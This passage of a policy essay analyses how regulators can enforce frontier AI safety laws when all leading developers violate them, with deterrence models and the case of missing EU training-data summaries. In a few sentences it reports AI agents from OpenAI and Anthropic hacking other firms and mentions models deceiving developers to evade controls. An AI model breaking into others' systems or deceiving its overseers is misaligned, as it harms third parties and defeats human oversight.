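# Enforcing AI safety rules when every frontier developer has broken them

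## What a shared violation is and which rules frontier developers can break

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. Seven months later, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summaries from the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

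A shared violation occurs when all or nearly all the companies covered by a rule break it in the same way, whether or not they acted together. Business regulators usually assume that most companies obey the rules, and they spend much of their effort finding the few that don't. In a shared violation, they instead have to decide which of the guilty companies to pursue and how severe a penalty the industry and its customers can withstand.

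Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Lawmakers in Europe and several US states have written rules against the most serious harms the models might cause or help people cause, such as building a biological weapon or running a cyberattack without human supervision. The few companies covered by these rules build similar products under similar commercial pressure, so if one of them gains by breaking a rule, the others probably would too.

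The training-data case fits the definition because the violation was shared among the frontier developers, though not among everyone under the rule. The duty also covers small developers, and some of them had published good summaries.

### Cartel, parallel and apparent violations

Companies can break a rule together by agreement. Suppose managers at four developers agreed to skip an expensive safety test that the law required before release. They would have formed a cartel, and the agreement could break antitrust law as well as the safety rule. A cartel leaves evidence in messages and in participants' memories, and any member can give that evidence to the authorities.

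Developers can commit a parallel violation without any contact with each other. Each faces the same regulator and the same burden of compliance, and each decides independently to break the rule. Competition pushes in the same direction, because a developer that spends six weeks on a test its rivals skip will release its model six weeks after them. The enforcer has to prove each breach separately, because proof that one company skipped the test doesn't show that another did.

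Other violations are only apparent, because the rule's wording is ambiguous. Each company's lawyers choose the reading that most favors their client, and they all arrive at the same one. When a court settles the meaning, it may find that all the companies broke the rule or that none did. The EU may already face such a dispute. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches in an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms.

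The three can look identical from outside, because the public sees only that the same document is missing from five websites. An enforcer who mistakes an apparent violation for a parallel one may punish companies for a reasonable reading of a bad rule, and lose in court. An enforcer who makes the opposite mistake may rewrite a rule that was clear enough and leave every violator unpunished. In the training-data case, Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that the companies were using the year between when the duty began and when the Commission could enforce it. Their account contains no evidence of an agreement, so this was most likely a parallel violation.

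### When a penalty deters

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treated breaking the law as a choice under risk. In its simplest form, for a company that cares only about average profit, the account comes down to one inequality. The company complies when

*g* < *p* × *F*

where *g* is its gain from the breach, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the size of the punishment. The product *p* × *F* is the expected penalty.

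Suppose a developer would earn an extra $40 million by skipping a required test and releasing a month early, and the fine is $100 million. If the chance of punishment is one in two, the expected penalty is $50 million and the developer runs the test. If the chance is one in five, the expected penalty falls to $20 million and the developer profits more by skipping it. The lawmaker could restore deterrence by raising the fine above $200 million, or the regulator could do it by raising the chance of punishment above 40%.

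Real companies also worry about their reputation, and many people who work in them would rather obey the law. Both reduce the penalty needed to deter violations. But a developer that believes it is racing for a dominant position may value a month's lead at far more than $40 million.

In theory, the cheapest way to deter violations is to set a huge fine and inspect very rarely, because inspectors cost money and writing a higher fine into a statute costs nothing. Becker recognized that his own model implied this. This approach works only if companies believe the enforcer will impose the fine.

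That belief depends on more than detection. The chance of punishment is the chance that the regulator discovers the breach, times the chance that it then pursues the company, times the chance that the penalty survives in court. With values of 80%, 50% and 50%, the result is the one in five used in the example. Of the three, only whether to pursue the company is the regulator's own decision, and it makes that decision after the breach. By then a penalty cannot undo the breach. It will take lawyers and years to impose, and it may also hurt customers and workers who did nothing wrong. The regulator benefits mainly from the penalty's effect on future conduct.

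A credible threat is a penalty that the enforcer would still choose to impose after the rule has been broken. Managers can predict what the regulator will prefer to do after a breach, and if they expect a warning letter, the fine in the statute will not deter them. A smaller penalty can therefore deter more than a larger one if companies think it is more likely to be imposed. A $100 million fine with a 50% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $50 million, while a $1 billion fine that companies think has a 2% chance has an expected cost of $20 million. An enforcer is more credible if its legal powers are already in force, it has enough staff to finish a case, and it has punished someone before.

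### The rules and their maximum penalties

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws in force that impose safety duties written for frontier developers, with fines for violations. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary framework that companies can join.

| Rule | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
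|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | California attorney general | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | New York attorney general | Starts January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
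| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois attorney general | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US federal framework | Nobody | Voluntary, since June 2026 | None |

**The EU AI Act.** Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. These are generally models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or add one below it. According to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, these developers must assess and reduce severe risks, test and secure their models, and track and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise, for example,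 to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within five. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the penalty clause as it stood on July 27, 2026. Under that clause, the Commission can fine a provider that infringes the rules "intentionally or negligently", withholds information from the Commission, supplies misleading information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company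 its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

**California's SB 53.** AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of such models. It must report a critical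 safety incident within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

The fine for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Under the same section, the fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but does not face it.

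The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. In the earlier example, where a developer stood to gain $40 million, it would not deter even if punishment were certain. The developer would comply only if it expected the attorney general to prove more than 40 violations. The penalty section has no rule for counting violations, so the total penalty could depend on whether one neglected test on one model counts as one violation or many. The low maximum suits the law's purpose better than it suits deterrence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and the state checking their claims.

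Under that design, every company has the same duty to follow its framework, but each writes its own, so a company that promises little has few commitments it could violate. A developer can also change a promise it finds inconvenient, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

Some dangerous conduct falls outside SB 53. Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law did not cover a 2026 hack by OpenAI's AI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Even if every developer had such an incident, the attorney general would have no shared violation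 to prosecute. The California governor's office has since recommended safety standards set by the state and a power to order an emergency shutdown, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but neither is law yet.

**New York and Illinois.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so the responsible state office has funding that does not depend on the yearly budget. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that lawmakers cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect.

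Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, to check whether it wrote, published and followed its framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe, but the audits should make breaches easier to discover. The fines match New York's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the attorney general can seek them.

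**The federal framework.** A June 2026 executive order lets companies give the US government access to their models before release. Participation is voluntary, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, so a company that stays out breaks no rule. The government can also pressure companies in other ways, and that same month it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. But a developer cannot comply in advance with that kind of power the way it can with a published safety duty.

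Under each of the binding laws, only one public body can seek a fine, and it is not required to. The Commission "may" impose fines, and New York's attorney general "may" bring an action. New York's law also expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations.

### How few companies the rules cover

Only a few companies matter most for the rules on catastrophic risk. The federal government's agreements to test models before release give a rough count. CSIS counts five companies that have signed one: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Adding Meta makes six. The EU's training-data duty covers many more. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, run by researchers in Dublin, listed summaries from more than two dozen providers, by then including OpenAI, Google and xAI.

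Taking a frontier developer's model off the market disrupts customers more than closing one of a city's five thousand restaurants for breaking the hygiene code. Each developer is a large share of its sector, and hospitals, banks, software companies and government departments may have built their own systems on its models. They can switch to a rival's model after some weeks or months of rewriting and testing, but if a regulator removes every frontier model for the same breach, they have nothing of equal quality to switch to.

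Because there are so few frontier developers, the enforcer can know every company it regulates, and a single finished case deals with a fifth or a sixth of the industry. The companies can watch one another just as easily. Each can check its rivals' websites to see whether they have published a required document, and then do the same without communicating. This makes it hard for an investigator to tell a cartel from companies that copied each other.

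## Why a threat of punishment weakens when everyone breaks the rule

When a frontier developer sees that all its rivals have broken a rule, it has reason to expect a lighter punishment if it does the same. The regulator may lack the staff to pursue every company, or may fear that taking every model off the market would harm the public. A developer that is alone in obeying the rule may also lose customers to its rivals.

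### More violators than the agency can pursue

Suppose a safety rule covers five developers. Each would gain $100 million by breaking it, and the fine is $220 million. The agency discovers every breach but has the staff to finish only two cases a year. When more than two developers break the rule, it picks two at random to pursue.

| Developers breaking the rule | Chance that each one pays the fine | Expected penalty ($ million) | Average profit from the breach ($ million) |
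|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 220 | −120 |
| 2 | 100% | 220 | −120 |
| 3 | 67% | 147 | −47 |
| 4 | 50% | 110 | −10 |
| 5 | 40% | 88 | +12 |

Breaking the rule pays only if all five developers do it. If all five comply, a developer that breaks the rule alone gains $100 million but is certain to pay a $220 million fine, so each keeps complying. If all five break the rule, each makes an average profit of $12 million. A developer that began to comply would lose that profit, so each keeps breaking the rule. Game theorists call both situations equilibria, because no developer can do better by changing its conduct alone. The gain, the fine and the agency's staff are the same in both, so which one the developers end up in depends on what they expect of one another.

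The agency looks busier in the bad equilibrium, where it collects $440 million in fines every year while five developers keep breaking the rule. It never fines anyone in the good equilibrium.

*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, has a smaller version with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each faces an average penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying. So both break it, and the authorities punish one of them every round. If the authorities could punish both, Al and Bob would comply and neither would pay a penalty.

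Extra capacity can therefore reduce the number of penalties as well as the number of violations. With five developers, the capacity to finish a third case each year would be enough to deter violations, because the expected penalty would be $132 million even if everyone broke the rule. The increase could be temporary, because once all five developers comply, two cases a year are enough to keep them complying.

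Economists disagree about how to predict which equilibrium people will settle into. Baker and Miceli (2024), in *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game*, compare several methods for ordinary crime, where a high crime rate can overwhelm the police. One method assumes that players settle on the equilibrium that pays them best. By that method, the five developers would all break the rule, since each would then earn $12 million instead of nothing. Another method assumes that players choose the safer course when they can't be sure of one another. It predicts that the developers would comply, because a developer that breaks the rule loses money on average if even one rival obeys it. If a developer thinks each rival has the same, independent chance of breaking the rule, breaking it is profitable on average only when that chance is above about 88%.

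Frontier developers can sometimes be confident that their rivals have also broken a rule, because anyone can see whether a company has published a required document. But a missing document is also easy to prove, so an agency could probably bring five such cases almost as easily as two. A skipped safety test is much harder to prove, because the agency needs internal records and people who can interpret them. An agency's limited capacity should therefore weaken the threat of punishment most when a breach is common knowledge within the industry but hard for the agency to prove.

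The example is pessimistic in other ways too. An agency that cannot finish five cases this year might finish the rest over the next two years, if the law lets it bring old cases. But a developer racing for a lead may not care much about a fine three years away. A legislature could also pay for more investigators. *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) finds that several equilibria arise when an enforcer fixes its resources in advance and cannot add to them later, but also that increasing those resources can sometimes make crime worse. Finally, the 40% chance of a fine assumes that the agency chooses its targets at random. An agency that announced its order of targets in advance could end the bad equilibrium with its existing staff.

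### Harm that grows with the number punished

Even a regulator with unlimited staff might not punish developers when all of them have broken a rule. Suppose that suspending one developer, which means taking its models off the market until it complies, would cost the public $50 million, because rivals could serve most of its customers. Suspending all five developers would cost $1 billion, because the customers would have nowhere to go. If either action would deter future breaches costing the public $300 million, the benefit would exceed the cost only when the regulator suspends one developer.

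The state has a net gain of $250 million if it suspends a lone violator and a net loss of $700 million if it suspends all five. Developers can do the same calculation. If the state can only suspend every violator or none, they should expect the chance of punishment to fall from 100% when one developer breaks the rule to zero when all five do.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a government may abandon a plan even if it was the best one available when announced. Their argument assumes that everyone agrees on what is good for society and that people can predict, at least roughly, how the government will behave. In the simplest version there are two periods, and what people do in the first depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period, the government can no longer change what people did in the first, so it picks the best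 policy from that point on.

A government that chooses its policy after people have acted ignores how much the policy they expected affected their decisions, and how much those decisions mattered to society. Kydland and Prescott proved that the government's choice is the best overall only if one of these effects is zero. Neither is zero for a safety rule, because companies decide whether to comply by predicting the penalty, and the public cares whether they comply.

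Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody build. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would live somewhere else. But they know the government will protect them if enough of them build houses, so they build, and the government then pays for the dams. This happens even though the government considers all the future effects of its decision, because it cannot bind itself to its earlier threat. A regulator facing five violators can be in the same position.

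Acharya and Yorulmazer's *Too many to fail* (2007) models a regulator that decides what to do about failed banks only after they fail. If only a few fail, healthy banks can buy them, but if many fail, the regulator does best to rescue some or all of them. The banks foresee this, which gives them a reason to make similar investments so that they fail together.

Banks also have a reason not to copy each other. Farhi and Tirole (2012) explain in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that in this model a bank that survives while its rival fails can profit by buying it. The model assumes that the regulator rescues both banks if both fail, so they copy each other only if that rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival. A frontier developer would face a similar choice, because if it complied while the state suspended its rivals, it could win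 their customers. That gain might be large enough to make it comply, but only if it believed the state would suspend them.

In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, small banks have a stronger incentive than large ones to do what other banks do. The same is probably true of developers with few business customers. The state could suspend such a developer alone with little disruption, so that developer has the most to gain from breaking the rule when others break it too.

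In Farhi and Tirole's own model, the government has a different tool: it can help banks by cutting interest rates. Banks choose how much to borrow for short periods, which raises their profits but leaves them exposed if a shock hits them all. A rate cut helps every bank that needs to borrow, and much of its cost to the economy is the same however many banks are in trouble, so the government cuts rates only when enough of them are. Farhi and Tirole prove that each bank then has more reason to take risks when the others take them. When banks can choose which risks to take, they choose the same ones.

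An AI regulator can delay or relax a rule, which helps every developer at once. The regulator loses much of its credibility the first time it does this, whether one company benefits or five. So it would be unlikely to change a rule for one violator, but it might do so for the whole industry.

*Too Correlated to Fail* (Chari, 2014) uses a numerical example to show that a rescue policy can lead banks to make the same investments when they otherwise would not. Banks can invest in mortgages in New York, Florida or both. Each state has a 5% chance of a housing collapse, and the two never collapse together. In a collapse, 30% of that state's borrowers default, compared with 10% otherwise. The government pays off every failed mortgage if more than 25% of all mortgages fail.

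If every bank splits its money evenly between New York and Florida, at most 20% of mortgages fail and the government never rescues anyone, so each bank is right to spread its risk. Suppose instead that all the banks but one have invested only in New York. If New York collapses, 30% of mortgages fail and the government rescues every bank, including the one that spread its risk. If Florida collapses, there is no rescue, and 20% of that bank's mortgages fail, compared with 10% of the others'. Spreading its risk never leaves the bank better off than the others and sometimes leaves it worse off, so it invests only in New York too.

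Bank size makes no difference in this example. Farhi and Tirole likewise found that breaking banks into smaller ones would achieve nothing in their model. Splitting each frontier developer in two would not make a threat to suspend all of them any more credible, because ten small companies that broke the same rule would serve as many customers as five large ones.

### How far frontier AI resembles banking

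The comparison with banking depends on whether rivals could take over a suspended developer's users. If five developers of equal size share the market and the state suspends one, the other four each have to serve 25% more demand. The increase is 67% if the state suspends two and 150% if it suspends three. *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures* describes a similar problem in banking, where each new failure adds to the assets for sale and reduces the money that the surviving banks have to buy them.

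For AI, the scarce resource would be computing power, but rivals might be able to rent a suspended developer's data centers, which would still work. People who use a chatbot to draft emails could switch in minutes, but customers that have built their own systems on a model would need longer. Unless those customers had long notice, even a single suspension could do more harm than the example assumes.

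The threat to suspend AI developers is in one respect less credible than the threat to let banks fail. A government can let a bank fail by doing nothing, but it has to act to suspend a developer, and officials will find it easier to put off a suspension than to explain one to angry customers.

But nearly all of this harm comes from taking models off the market. Customers can keep using a model after its developer is fined, and a state could fine five developers as safely as one if the fines were small compared with their revenue. The banking models therefore explain reluctance to suspend developers much better than reluctance to fine them.

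### The deterrence trap

In the standard theory, a fine deters a crime only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of punishment. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, a law review article on punishing corporations, pointed out that this amount can be more than a company owns. In his example, a company with $10 million in wealth could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of punishment, so the fine would have to exceed $12.5 million. The company could not pay that, and threatening it with a fine larger than its wealth adds no deterrence. Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap. A court can threaten prison when an individual can't pay a large enough fine, but it cannot imprison a company.

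Courts may set fines well below what a company can pay. A severe fine falls largely on shareholders and others who had no part in the crime, and Coffee expected judges to refuse to impose one for that reason. Letting the company pay in installments helps less than it seems to, because a payment due in ten years costs the company much less than one due today unless the court charges high interest.

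A shared violation brings companies closer to the trap by lowering each one's chance of punishment. If *n* companies each gain *g* from a breach and the agency can finish only *k* cases, the fine must satisfy

*F* > *g* × *n* / *k*

whenever *n* is larger than *k*. With a gain of $100 million and two cases, the fine has to exceed $100 million for two violators, $250 million for five and $500 million for ten. The larger the fine becomes, the more harm it may do to people outside the company and the less likely a court is to uphold it. That lowers the chance of punishment further and raises the necessary fine again.

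For frontier developers, the legal maximum usually limits a fine before the company's wealth does. A one-in-five chance of paying the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover gives an expected penalty of 0.6% of turnover, or about two days' sales. A breach that brought in more than that would be profitable. In California, the same chance of paying the $1 million maximum gives an expected penalty of $200,000 per violation. Legislators could raise these limits. Coffee's original trap, in which a company lacks the money to pay a large enough fine, is harder to escape, and it applies to a young developer that spends its investors' money much faster than it earns its own.

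### Competition and common practice

Competition can make universal compliance and universal violation both equilibria, even when the agency has plenty of staff and the fine harms nobody else. Suppose every violator faces an expected penalty of $110 million, however many violators there are. A developer that breaks the rule alone gets ahead of its rivals and gains $60 million, which is less than the penalty, so it complies if the others do. But if it complies while all its rivals break the rule, it falls behind and loses $150 million, which is more than the penalty, so it breaks the rule too. When everyone breaks the rule, nobody gets ahead and each developer still faces the expected penalty. They would all be better off if they all complied, but each would be worse off complying alone.

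Farhi and Tirole describe the same pressure among banks, where a cautious bank earns less than its reckless rivals. They quote Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in summer 2007 that while the music plays "you have to get up and dance".

A manager can face more pressure to break the law than the company does. Coffee imagines an offense that is too risky for the company because it has a 40% chance of being detected. A middle manager may commit it anyway if obeying the law gives him a 50% chance of losing his job for missing a profit target. Coffee thought most corporate crime happened at or below middle management, because senior executives set the targets and left the methods to others. This fits a safety team that shortens a test to meet a release date. It fits less well when a company publishes no training-data summary, since senior executives would probably know.

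Common practice also gives people an excuse. Coffee observed that safety violations often involve questions of judgment, so employees can commit a breach without admitting to themselves that it is one. An employee who doesn't think his conduct is illegal sees little risk of punishment, and prosecutors may struggle to prove intent. Employees can even more easily believe that a shortened test was adequate if every other laboratory shortened it too.

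Courts have sometimes accepted similar reasoning. In 1857, after *Livingston v. Bank of New York*, American courts held that a bank's refusal to exchange its notes for gold or silver did not by itself prove fraud if banks in general were refusing. A bank that refused alone would have looked much more suspicious.

This excuse could matter in the EU, where the Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent infringements or for failing to cooperate with it. A developer could argue that it was not negligent because every expert company had understood the duty in the same way. That argument is reasonable when the law's wording is vague, but weak when the law plainly requires a document that nobody published. It should also be weaker under SB 53, because each developer breaks a promise it wrote itself. Common practice is more likely to affect what developers promise than to excuse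 them for breaking those promises.

### Why the threat can survive

These arguments show that a state may be unable to punish everyone severely, but not that it must let everyone go. Philippon and Wang (2023) make this reply to pessimists about banking in *Let the Worst One Fail*. They accept that a government will always support the banking system in a crisis, and in their basic model the banks' combined losses determine how much money it provides. But the government can still give more of that money to the banks that performed best and less to the worst. Each bank then has a reason to be more careful than the others, even though all of them know most will survive. Philippon and Wang prove that such a contest can reduce risk to the level that is best for society without a threat the government would later abandon.

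In the suspension example, the state could likewise suspend only the worst offender. Even after all five developers have broken the rule, this would cost the public $50 million, which the state can afford. Suppose the suspension would cost the developer $600 million. If each developer thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being the worst, its expected loss is $120 million, more than the $100 million it gained by breaking the rule. A developer can also lower its chance of being the worst by being more careful, so each has a reason to do a little better than the others.

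Philippon and Wang find that singling out the worst bank works less well when banks are poor substitutes for one another, because each then knows that the government would find its failure costly. The method can also break down if support for one bank spreads to others. The government may then save the whole system cheaply by rescuing the most connected bank, so that bank can take any risk it likes. A frontier developer that rented computing power to its rivals could be protected in a similar way, since suspending it might disrupt them too. The regulator must also be able to tell which developer behaved worst. It could do that if five companies had tested their models with different degrees of care, but not if all five had failed to publish the same document.

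Governments also keep some promises they have short-term reasons to break. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, but Kydland and Prescott point out that few people would seriously propose ending patent protection for that reason. People can see that canceling patents would discourage the next inventor. A regulator that expects to deal with the same five developers for many years has a similar reason to carry out its threats.

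Punishing every developer also avoids a common objection to punishing only one, that its rivals would take over the market. If all five developers pay in proportion to their revenue from AI, their relative positions hardly change. But equal treatment is hard to achieve, because a flat fine of $1 million matters more to a small company than to a large one, while a percentage of total turnover weighs most heavily on a company like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. Developers outside the law's reach pay nothing and may gain customers.

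Companies that broke the same rule may also have evidence against one another. Coffee noted that defendants in a joint case have an incentive to implicate each other in return for a lighter sentence. That incentive is a serious threat to a cartel, but a weaker one to developers that broke a safety rule separately. Coffee thought price-fixing was easier to expose than safety violations because many employees at several companies know about it, while a company can keep a safety violation to itself. A developer may suspect that a rival skipped a test, but it probably can't prove it unless it has hired someone who worked there.

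A single successful case could still change the whole group's behavior. In the example with five developers and two cases a year, each violator makes an average profit of $12 million as long as all five break the rule. Suppose the agency wins a court order that forces one of them to comply from then on. The remaining four now each face an expected penalty of $110 million for a gain of $100 million, so each would do better to comply. As they do, the expected penalty for any developer still breaking the rule rises until a $220 million fine is certain. This example is unusually easy because forcing one developer to comply is enough. If the breach were worth $130 million to each developer, the agency would have to bring two of them into compliance before the other three had a reason to comply.

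## Establishing what was broken, by whom, and whether compliance was possible

An agency that hopes to change a whole industry with one case needs to win that case. Before it accuses anyone, it has to establish that a binding rule was in force on the day of the breach, that the rule covered the conduct, and that each accused company broke the rule and could have obeyed it.

Three times in 2025 and 2026, the leading AI developers appeared to fail in the same way. The legal case against them is strong on missing training-data summaries and mixed on breaches of safety frameworks. It is weakest on AI agents that broke into other organizations' computers, although those incidents did the most obvious harm.

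### Training-data summaries

The AI Act itself imposes the duty to publish a summary, so a company can't avoid it by not signing the voluntary Code of Practice. xAI declined to sign the Code's transparency chapter but still had to publish a summary.

The European Commission set out the form for the summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, which appeared nine days before the duty began. The six-page form covers the kinds of training data, where they came from and how the company removed illegal content. Much of it is easy to fill in. Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a company describes the amount of text by ticking one of three size bands, and answers yes or no to whether it used licensed data, its own users' data and so on.

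If a developer put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025, it doesn't need a summary for that model until August 2, 2027. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may also leave gaps in that summary if it can't fill them despite its best efforts and explains why. Maynard argued in July 2026 that most of the missing summaries were due to this later deadline, not to developers defying the law.

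That is a fair defense for an old model, but the 2027 deadline does not excuse the new models that the leading developers had also released. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the duty began, Google's Gemini 3, and a new series from the French developer Mistral. Each came with only a brief description of its training data. Maynard's list of absences also included Fable 5, Anthropic's flagship at the time.

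An enforcer therefore has to decide model by model whether a company broke the rule. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for published summaries in January 2026 on the websites and in the model documentation of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They also used search engines and chatbots. They found no summary from any of these six leading developers, but found four from smaller developers and a similar but unlabeled document from Microsoft. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

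The situation had changed by August 7, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) excludes models with the 2027 deadline from the 20. By early December, the same Dublin lab (AIAL) reported that it had found 80 summaries and judged 46 missing. The number of summaries had roughly doubled, while the missing share had risen from 34% to 37%.

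The lab's researchers also grade each summary by asking up to 242 questions about it. They score each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), then multiply the score by a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much the information matters. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a company that gave a sufficient answer to the heavier one and no answer to the other would score 96%.

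The scores produce two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). On the scale in AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, a C means a score of at least 50% but below 60%, which the lab calls "marginal". In August the average was mostly a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The table gives some of the grades from early December and, for each developer, the number of models for which the lab thought a summary was owed but could not find one.

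| Developer | Model graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Other models missing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ | 0 |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
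| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |

In January none of the leading developers had published a summary. By December an enforcer would have needed different charges for different companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had models with no summary, while the complaint against xAI and Meta was that their summaries had too little detail.

Even when a summary is missing, it can be arguable whether the developer broke the rule. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that one summary might cover both models if OpenAI built Sol from Luna without changing it much.

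A poor grade is weaker evidence of a breach than a missing document. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and the researchers chose the grading weights themselves. They also counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that gave extra detail, so a company could lose marks for omitting something the law didn't require. A false summary could earn an A, because the researchers presumed that answers were accurate unless the summary contradicted itself.

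An enforcer would do better to look for specific omissions. Most developers disclosed using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated versions. Companies are asked on the form to list the websites their own crawlers visited, but the lab found no developer that had done so. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did.

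The companies have a partial defense on website disclosure. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of a requirement to list the top 10% of websites. A company could have listed too few because it misread that requirement, but it would be harder to explain listing none.

### Whether the developers could have published

By January 2026, small developers had shown they could complete the form. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public research project, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration in Poland, scored 88% and 71%. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. When the form asked whether it had trained the model on public datasets, Microsoft replied that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

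The comparison is imperfect because open developers advertise their openness, and some had less to disclose. Bria, an image-model company that scored well, trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires little detail. A company with a hundred data suppliers and several copyright lawsuits would need more time and more lawyers. It would also risk more lawsuits, because website owners could learn from its list that it had scraped their sites. Compliance would be harder for such a company but still possible, and lawmakers wanted copyright holders to have this information.

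Google's own publications are the best evidence that it could comply. As of December 2025, it had published only a short description of the data behind Gemini 3 Pro. By July 2026, it had published a summary for the same model on the Commission's form. So it either had the necessary information all along or recovered it within eight months.

Many summaries appeared close to the date the Commission could begin fining companies. Maynard counted 11 models with summaries in July, and the lab counted 39 on August 7. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, so these companies published before receiving one. We would expect this timing if the prospect of a fine changed their behavior.

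The increase could have other explanations. Different people made the counts using different methods, and the lab found some of the summaries by accident, so part of the increase may reflect better searching. Lawyers may have needed a year to agree on how to fill in a new form. Open Future suggested that the companies were playing "a game of chicken", each waiting for a rival to publish first. If so, one early summary could have prompted the rest, regardless of the Commission's powers.

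An enforcer could test these explanations against the companies' internal records. If a company finished a summary in March and held it until July, its lawyers' difficulty with the form did not cause the delay. OpenAI said it was publishing summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

### Safety frameworks

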